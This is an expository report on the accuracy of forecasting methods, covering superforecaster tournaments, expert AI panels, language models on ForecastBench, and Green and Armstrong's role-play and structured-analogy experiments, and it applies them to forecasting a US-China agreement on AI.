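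Some people are consistently good at forecasting, however. Tetlock later helped run large tournaments, and the most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

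A treaty on AI may take decades, and evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over such periods is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who consults arms control experts. But the study deliberately focused on things that change slowly, so its findings may not apply to AI, which changes quickly.

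### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

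Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that individual participants still did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suited both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

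Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
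| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The participants were therefore not sceptical of all new technology, and a general warning that forecasters underestimate change would have made their climate forecasts worse.

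The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. People who expected a catastrophe were about as accurate in forecasting the next three years as people who didn't. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, and a rough measure tends to hide a correlation. But nobody can dismiss either side of the argument about catastrophic risk by citing its forecasting record so far.

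### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey planned to continue through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see whose forecasts come true and who changes their mind.

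In an early question, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The survey, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), ran in August and September 2025 with 277 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and a quarter said 30% or less.

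The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with AI's help in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey and more than 13 years before the deadline. The median forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with an early solution, so the median forecast did not clearly fail. A later forecast did much worse, with a score of 0.90. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

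Some experts quoted by Astral Codex Ten see nothing strange in the forecasting record on AI, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Progress on one AI task also tends to come with progress on others, so a series of bad forecasts may be one big mistake. Other experts suspect that the usual technique fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and then adjust a little. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, may have done better on AI than foxes, who draw on many, by assuming that models keep improving as developers add computing power.

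The underestimates continued into 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

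In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

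The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as the event in the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. It supports the first group's view that a government would soon act against a powerful model, but also the second group's view that it would act after the release. An official who wants to know how governments behave would learn more from this order than from the question's score, which reflects only that the event had not yet happened.

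In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Some countries that sign an agreement on AI could therefore change their political systems while it is still in force.

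### The dispute over a 23% forecast

The experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first reported this, wrongly, as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030.

Yarrow Bouchard criticised the report on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, pointing out that the share of a panel that chooses an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be far higher than 55%. The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

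Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 10% to do so if it isn't. The institute scores estimates of this share by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is the expected share, which is 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer.

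The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, and the panel's verdict gives researchers a way to score the forecasts. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. titotal suggested asking people directly what they believe and then adding a question that can be scored, which would have avoided the problem with little extra work.

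Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed far too much progress, and so made fast progress seem normal. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and humans still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. A member of the research team replied that experts who expected even less progress could choose the slow scenario, and that some thought AI had already reached it. Events in mathematics, at least, have supported this reply.

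Wording matters even more when probabilities are tiny. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When the researchers asked for odds instead, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

### What a record on AI says about agreements

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance, but this doesn't mean they also underestimate the chances of an agreement about it. AI capabilities have grown with investment and computing power, while an agreement depends on what a few governments decide, so an expert who misjudges the speed of AI progress can still understand the Chinese and US governments well.

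Forecasts of agreements depend indirectly on forecasts of AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and that the chance of a treaty is 40% with rapid progress and 10% without it. The overall chance of a treaty is then 16%. If rapid progress is actually 60% likely, the chance of a treaty rises to 28%. But rapid progress might instead make winning the race so attractive that a treaty becomes less likely, say 5% instead of 10%. The same correction then lowers the overall chance from 9% to 7%. Whether the correction raises or lowers the chance of a treaty depends on whether danger or ambition influences governments more, and models of racing differ on this point.

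Accuracy scores can also make people who forecast rare events look more skilled than they are. Imagine 20 periods in which two countries could sign a treaty, and they sign in only one. Someone who says 0% every time has an average Brier score of 0.05, and someone who always says 5% scores 0.048. Both scores look excellent, though neither person gave any warning of the treaty. A forecaster who says 5% in the 19 quiet periods and 60% in the right one scores 0.010. To recognise that skill, researchers need questions about agreements that governments signed as well as ones they didn't. There are too few recent agreements on AI to provide many questions of the first kind.

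### Forecasts of a US-China agreement

In October 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, a 30% chance by 2035 and a 37% chance by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*). These figures imply that if there is no treaty by 2030, the chance of one in the next five years is only 12.5% (10 percentage points out of the remaining 80). The forecasters evidently thought that the late 2020s offered the best opportunity. They made these forecasts long before *Pacing the Frontier* and the two presidential summits of 2026, so the figures are a baseline rather than a current estimate.

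Foreign-policy experts were also pessimistic in a more recent survey. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. Respondents placed AI governance in 2035 on a slider between fully coherent, with all major countries following common, enforced rules, and fully fragmented, with each major country running its own system. The published median was 29 out of 100, where higher numbers mean more coherence, and more than 80% of the ratings were below 50. Respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries.

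The experts' ratings are not probabilities, so a rating of 29 does not mean a 29% chance, and nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for these experts in 2035. The results also depend on who responded. Of those who gave their location, 84% were based in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Only 32% of the oldest group expected the ability to build leading models to stay limited to a few actors, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. This difference matters because a treaty between two governments will not be enough if dozens of countries and companies can build such models.

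Much also depends on what counts as an agreement. Mantic's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits* is a question about a joint statement from official talks on AI, taken from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Senior officials must endorse the statement, but two separate documents can qualify if they are almost identical and appear within 24 hours of each other. Scott Bessent's claim in November that the presidents had agreed on human control of military decisions would not qualify, since no written statement contained it. The dialogue and reporting channel announced in September would be harder to judge, because the two governments confirmed them in separate documents.

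None of these forecasts is about whether AI development will slow down. The Good Judgment Open question resolved within weeks because a joint statement was enough, and the two governments could just as easily issue a statement about AI that limits nothing. A negotiator who reads that an agreement is 50% likely should first find out the minimum the governments would have to do for it to count.

### Language models as forecasters

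The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test with a constantly renewed set of questions. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters were still ahead. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute announced that by July 2026 it could no longer detect a difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several AI systems. Earlier that year, the median superforecaster on LEAP had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

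Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the claim, disputed it in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate. The institute corrects for the difference between old and new questions, but admits the correction becomes less reliable over time.

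Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, which they can see on many questions. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten those prices by August, after allowing for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore have come close to the best humans on these questions just by repeating the price.

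Live contests are better evidence, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that in studies of questions that have already resolved, information about the answer can leak to the model, and live contests avoid this problem. Professional forecasters on Metaculus were well ahead of AI systems in the second quarter of 2025, but Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that their lead was narrow by the spring of 2026. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his view.

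These results come mostly from short-run questions, many with plenty of data. LEAP participants warned that AI struggles with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse and context matters more, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). A first agreement to limit AI would be an extreme case of this. An analyst could use AI to forecast hundreds of questions about such an agreement in an afternoon, but if the forecasts come from similar models, averaging them will not remove the errors they share.

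People who draft agreements most need conditional forecasts, such as whether development would slow down if both countries accepted inspectors. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Even an accurate forecast could mislead, because countries that accept inspectors may already have meant to slow down. The same selection effect distorts studies of treaties.

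The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, to test whether AI can identify real causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, repeating this many times to see what the decision caused. They can compare the results with the AI's forecasts. This measures causal forecasting directly, but only in a world with far simpler rules than international politics.

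## Tests of the methods against each other

Forecasting methods can be compared more fairly when the people using them answer the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared game theory, role-play and unaided judgement this way. He also mentions a New Zealand power company, Contact Energy, whose executives role-played their competitors to learn how a newly reorganised electricity market would behave. The results were so different from what the executives expected that they ignored them. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had been right and that game theory had been no help.

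### Six conflicts and three groups of forecasters

Green used six real conflicts, most of them disguised. Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand more state support. An appliance maker wanted a supermarket chain to stock its goods. American football players demanded 55% of their league's revenue, and nurses in New Zealand wanted a pay rise. British Steel had to decide whether to buy new plants. The board of the drug company Upjohn was in conflict with consumers of its medicine Panalba.

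In the artists' case, forecasters read about the fictional country of Histavia, where the government would buy an artist's work for up to a year. After that, the artist had to find private buyers or another job. Members of the main artists' union had occupied the most valuable room in the leading art museum. They refused to leave until the government relaxed the scheme's entry rules and let artists stay in it indefinitely. The government's two negotiators worried about public opinion before the next election, while the two union leaders were confident of public support. Forecasters chose one of six outcomes:

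- The government relaxes the entry rules and lets artists stay indefinitely.
- It extends the time limit to two or three years.
- It extends the time limit and relaxes the entry rules.
- It only relaxes the entry rules.
- It changes nothing.
- It ends the scheme.

The real government gave the artists what they wanted, the first of the possible outcomes. Only one of 18 game theorists and two of 39 people using unaided judgement chose this outcome, while four of the 14 role-playing groups reached it.

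Over the whole experiment, 290 people, mostly students, made 207 forecasts by reading the descriptions and picking an outcome. Another 21 people, all game theorists, made 99 forecasts in their own time. A further 933 people, also mostly students, were role-players. Each read a description of one role and then negotiated in character with a group, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as its forecast, giving 158 forecasts in total.

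The table shows how often each method was right. "Chance" is the success rate of someone who picks outcomes at random, and the averages give every conflict equal weight.

| | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six conflicts | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| Panalba only | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| The other five | 28% | 27% | 28% | 61% |

### The conflict with only one side

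The game theorists' nine-point lead over unaided judgement comes almost entirely from one conflict, Panalba, where they were 50 points ahead. That adds about eight points to their average lead across the six conflicts.

Panalba was also the only conflict without two interacting parties. The role-players all played members of Upjohn's board, and nobody represented the consumers or the drug regulator. Forecasters therefore had no opponent's reactions to anticipate, although anticipating them is the main purpose of game theory. The economist Herbert Gintis has argued that people behave like the self-interested actors of economics in anonymous markets, but differently when they deal with each other directly. Green suggested that this could explain why game theorists did so well on Panalba and so poorly elsewhere. It would also mean that ordinary economics could have predicted Upjohn's decision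 just as well.

J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School, dropped Panalba for this reason in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He had collected most of the role-play data in earlier experiments. He had already argued in *Role Playing* (2001) that the method suits conflicts between interacting groups, which makes it less suspicious that he dropped the game theorists' best result after seeing it. Role-play also stays far ahead with or without Panalba. When Armstrong also left out each of the other five conflicts in turn, role-players were right 56% to 69% of the time, and game theorists 22% to 33%.

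### Three more conflicts

*Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2002), a published comment on Green's experiment, suggested that some kinds of conflict may suit game theorists better than others. Green therefore looked up real conflicts that game theorists had tried to forecast, and added three of similar kinds to the study. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the results for these three and the five original conflicts other than Panalba.

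The three new cases were an employee's dispute about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a dispute between Syria and Iraq, the only conflict between governments. By 1975, Syria had built a dam on the Euphrates and begun to fill its reservoir, which left less water for Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called a meeting. Forecasters read a description that called the two countries "Midistan" and "Deltaland". They had to predict whether Syria would release more water, as it did, or whether Iraq would bomb the dam or declare war.

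The game theorists did better on the new conflicts, with 39% right. Across all eight conflicts, however, they were right 31% of the time, no more often than students using unaided judgement. The working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (Green, 2004), reports 32% for the students. Role-players were right 62% of the time and beat the game theorists on every conflict. If the two methods were equally accurate, role-play would have about a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons.

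Few people would have guessed this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for unaided novices.

A wrong forecast can still be useful, so Green also had five people rate how helpful each possible answer would have been on a scale from 0 to 10. Forecasts from role-play averaged 6.6 and those from game theorists averaged 4.3, while answers picked at random would have averaged 4.1.

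Repeating a role-play with new groups helps even more. The groups' most common decision was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, whereas the game theorists' most common answer was correct for three. The groups were wrong about the artists' protest, where they most often settled on a longer time limit. An outcome that only a minority of groups reach can still be a useful warning. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher, which ended with the two sides cancelling the contract. 42% of role-plays ended that way, while people using unaided judgement put the chance at 12%.

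### Structured analogies

Role-play needs groups of people who are free at the same time. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a procedure that one expert can complete alone, typically in half an hour. They suspected that people who forecast from past cases usually find one that supports their opinion and stop looking. Their procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the conflict and, if possible, lists the outcomes it could have.
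2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can.
4. The expert lists how each case resembles and differs from the conflict, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. In this trial, the forecast was the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

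Green and Armstrong reproduce one expert's answers about the telephone takeover. CenturyTel had offered to sell its mobile business to a larger rival, Alltel. Alltel refused, and instead bid for the whole company at 40% above its share price. CenturyTel's board turned this down. The expert thought of three cases:

| Similar case | Similarity | Outcome it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a bank | 8 | Alltel buys the company at about the price it offered |
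| Merger of government agencies | 4 | Alltel buys the company at a much higher price |
| Merger of two facilities | 3 | Alltel buys only the mobile business |

The bank has the highest rating, so the rule forecasts a takeover at about the price offered. Alltel bought only the mobile business, as the case the expert rated least similar had suggested. The procedure cannot correct an expert's poor judgement of which similarities matter, and only one of its 12 forecasts for this conflict was right.

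It did better elsewhere. The table combines the results for all eight conflicts, in percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Supermarket plan | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
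| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Steel plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Part of the benefit came from using a rule, instead of the expert's judgement, to turn the expert's analogies into a forecast. In 22 cases where experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. The choice of rule also matters, as four other rules that Green and Armstrong tried, which used all the analogies, were right only 39% or 40% of the time. They chose the original rule before testing its accuracy,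 so they did not select it for its results, but its lead over unaided judgement may be smaller in a new trial.

The most impressive figure is 60% accuracy, for experts who thought of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. It is based on only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. Green and Armstrong had expected direct experience to help, but they also divided their data in several other ways, and the best result among many small subgroups is usually partly due to luck. Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy.

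### Game theorists or game theory?

Green had emailed 558 game theorists to recruit the first 21. Some addresses no longer worked, and many people never replied. Of the 90 who gave a reason for refusing, 72 said they were too busy. The other 18 said that their speciality didn't apply, that game theory was the wrong tool, or that they needed more information.

Armstrong replied that five to 20 experts are enough, because each draws on knowledge of many people's behaviour. He also thought that volunteers would tend to be the most capable and interested experts, which should have favoured game theory. His reply about numbers is more convincing than his reply about who took part, because the volunteers may have been confident rather than capable, and Green notes that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

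A more serious problem is that the volunteers may not have used much game theory. Five economics students read the volunteers' explanations of their forecasts and rated how far each volunteer had applied game theory, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Green acknowledged in 2005 that he had no evidence that anyone had built a formal model. He had defined game theory from the start as what game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem.

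On that definition, the experiment shows what a government would get if it asked game theorists for a quick opinion. The volunteers averaged nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Those who spent longer were no more accurate, but this compares minutes with perhaps an hour or two, so it is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be if economists developed it over months.

The comparison between unaided and role-playing participants is more informative. Both groups were mostly students and had similar materials, yet the role-players were twice as accurate. Green did not randomly assign all the participants to a method, but prior knowledge of the conflicts is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Acting out a negotiation seems to reveal reactions that people overlook when they only think about it.

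*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post, summarises two other comments on the experiment. George Wright suggested that people have relevant experience of conflict but recognise its relevance only once they are in the role-play. Bolton argued that designing a role-play requires game theory. Somebody does have to decide who the parties are and what they want, but a good journalist could do that without game theory, and Green based several of his descriptions on press reports.

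### Few conflicts, chosen by the researchers

Green and Armstrong used only eight conflicts, which they chose themselves. They might unintentionally have picked ones that were interesting because ordinary judgement failed. Armstrong checked this by comparing the three conflicts that unaided judges found easiest with the three they found hardest. Role-play reduced errors by about half in both groups, so a bias towards difficult cases doesn't explain its advantage.

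This check cannot show that the conflicts are representative of those that governments face. Seven of the eight took place within one country, and six were about pay or business. For most of the conflicts, the researchers compiled the list of possible outcomes after the conflict had ended, so the right answer was always on it. Someone forecasting a live dispute may leave the eventual outcome off the list.

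Armstrong is not a neutral defender of the experiment either. He supplied much of the data and agreed with the journal's editor that the journal would accept Green's paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. He argued that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists, who had unlimited time and knew that Green would publish their names. He also recommended that somebody who believed in game theory repeat the experiment.

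### Prediction and insight

Several of the game theorists who refused to take part objected to the task itself. One wrote that his aim was "not to predict what shall happen here" but to help a player act in its own interests. Another thought game theory was most useful for thinking a situation through. Green also quotes the Stanford economist Robert Wilson as saying that the theory "does not offer any specific answers to any specific situation".

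Green first answered that other game theorists do recommend game theory for forecasting, some of them in a well-known textbook. *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002), his reply to the commentators, also suggests that the theory's other uses may be ill founded if it cannot forecast.

This is partly right. Advice to include penalties in a treaty relies on a prediction that governments will behave differently if they face them. But that prediction is about the effect of a change, whereas Green's forecasters had to predict the outcome of a single dispute. Green's experiments are therefore evidence against using game theorists as forecasters, but only weak evidence against using models to design agreements.

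### Later tests

In 2005, Green could find no similar comparison of methods by anyone except himself and Armstrong. The main results therefore come from two researchers who expected role-play to do well and reused the same conflicts. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest real conflicts for a new test, but by 2002 none had done so.

Erev, Roth and colleagues later pointed out that one well-chosen experiment can show that a theory's prediction is false, but is less suited to showing how good an approximation the theory gives across many games. The same applies to real conflicts, and eight are too few to establish which method suits which kind of conflict. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who forecasts with formal models, welcomed forecasting tournaments as a way to improve his method, according to Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011). Green's volunteers did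 not test his approach, which starts from the main players' beliefs and aims.

Political scientists have also argued about whether theory improves statistical forecasts of civil war. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis built a model guided by theories of how conflicts escalate. Beger, Morgan and Ward claimed that models without such guidance did better. In *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction* (2021), Blair and Sambanis replied that this conclusion depended entirely on whether to smooth the curves that compare how many wars each model correctly predicts with how many false alarms it raises. If such a minor technical choice can reverse the ranking, the two kinds of model are probably close in accuracy. Neither side tested role-play or game theorists.

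### Using the results for decisions about AI

Of the eight conflicts, the dispute over the Euphrates is the closest to a negotiation over AI, since two armed governments distrusted each other and a third tried to mediate. Forecasts from role-play and structured analogies were right about 90% of the time, those from game theorists 75%, and those from unaided students and experts only about half. This is encouraging, particularly as the role-players were students and not diplomats. But the figures for the three more successful methods each come from only 8 to 12 forecasts of one event, which ended peacefully. Students may be reluctant to start a war in a classroom, and this could explain why role-play predicted the outcome correctly. The experiments cannot rule this out, because none of the eight conflicts ended in war.

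The lesson most likely to apply to AI negotiations is that an expert's confident opinion about what another government will decide deserves little weight by itself. A government planning to offer China looser chip controls in return for inspections could have ten separate groups role-play the meeting and count how many reach a deal. Green estimated that ten role-plays would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description of the situation. These negotiations would need more preparation, but the expense would still be tiny compared with the damage from a failed summit.

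Organisers should use many independent groups, because a single elaborate exercise produces only one outcome. They could also give half the groups a different offer to see whether the result changes. Green and Armstrong did not test forecasts of an offer's effect, so a negotiator should treat any difference between the two halves as a suggestion rather than a measurement.

The method is much less suitable for questions such as whether a treaty will limit AI by 2035. Green's conflicts had known parties, a short list of outcomes and a decision that was fairly near in time. A treaty would depend on many decisions over several years, by governments and companies whose leaders, technology and aims may change. Intelligence Rising covers a period that long, but its facilitators have used it to explore possible futures, and nobody has scored its forecasts.

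The briefing is another weak point. Both sides in a pay dispute know roughly what a strike would cost, but the parties in AI disagree about how dangerous racing is, and role-players will probably behave differently if they are told a catastrophe is likely. A role-play can thus rest on a doubtful assumption, just as a formal model can. Green and Armstrong recommend getting advice on the description of the situation from experts who are unbiased or who have opposing biases. For AI, it would make sense to write one briefing for each view of the danger and compare the results.

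Structured analogies face a shortage of precedents, but it is less severe than it seems because the procedure needs similar decisions, not similar technologies. Somebody who has negotiated inspections of chemical plants or missile bases may know several useful cases firsthand. Rating them is harder. If an expert gives nuclear arms control a 7 and the failed controls on encryption a 6, the rule bases the forecast on the nuclear case, and a change of two points reverses it. A forecast that depends on such small differences is hardly better than a guess, so an administrator should report how often this happens across the experts.

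The experiments also do not show that role-play would beat today's best forecasters. Green compared role-play with forecasts by students and game theorists, before forecasting tournaments had identified superforecasters. His forecasters mostly chose a single answer rather than giving probabilities, so their results cannot be compared directly with Brier scores. A new trial could give superforecasters, AI systems and role-playing groups the same unresolved disputes between governments, and score their forecasts when the disputes end.

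## Studies that join models to cases or expert estimates

Game theorists can work out what follows from people's goals, but historians and country specialists usually know more about what those goals are. Some researchers therefore combine the methods by building a model around one past case, testing a general model on several cases, or using experts' estimates as inputs to a model of a negotiation.

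### Analytic narratives

In *Analytic Narratives* (1998), Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast each used a model to explain a historical puzzle, such as why the United States held together for decades before its Civil War. Levi and Weingast's *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies* (2022) describes three steps. The researcher first studies the history to identify the main players, their aims, the points where they had a choice, and the rules. The researcher then models the sequence of moves and derives an outcome. The last step is to work out what else should be true if the model is right and check it against the historical record.

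*What Are Analytic Narratives?* (Mongin, 2016) explains how Greif's study of medieval Genoa joins a model to a case. Elected consuls governed the city from 1096. Its clans kept the peace until 1164 and then fought for 30 years, although the constitution had not changed. In Greif's model, clans divide their resources between deterring each other and trading together. Whichever clan controls the city also bears the burden of foreign wars, so control is worth less when the German emperor threatens Genoa. The clans can then devote less to deterrence and more to trade. When the threat fades, control becomes more tempting and peace is harder to keep.

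In 1194 Genoa appointed a podestà, a magistrate from outside the city. He had troops, and his pay gave him a reason to side with whichever clan was attacked, so clans no longer gained by starting a fight. Greif supported this explanation by looking at podestàs in other Italian cities.

### How coffee exporters formed a cartel

Bates's chapter is closer to modern diplomacy. From 1962 to 1989, the International Coffee Organization regulated coffee prices by setting export quotas for its members, of which Brazil and Colombia were the largest producers. According to Mongin's *Analytic Narrative* (2010), Bates explained how the organization began by telling the story three times. After each telling, he used a formal argument to explain part of what had happened, then addressed the unexplained part in the next telling.

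He began with Brazil and Colombia's failure to bring other producers into a cartel. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a small exporter has 100 bags of coffee, which sell for $40 each without a cartel and $50 each if exporters hold back a tenth of their crop. The exporter earns $4,000 without a cartel and $4,500 as a member, but $5,000 if it stays out and sells everything while the others hold back. If every exporter reasons this way, no cartel forms. This reasoning explains the failure, but not how the organisation came to exist.

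In the second telling, Brazil and Colombia used the threat of communism to draw in the United States, their main customer. A large importer could solve the problem of cheating. Under the agreement, each member's shipments needed a certificate of origin, and importing members turned away any that lacked one. They could also limit what they bought from non-members. But Congress had reservations, so the Cold War alone did not explain why the United States accepted. In the third telling, it accepted once the large companies that sold Brazilian and Colombian coffee supported the deal.

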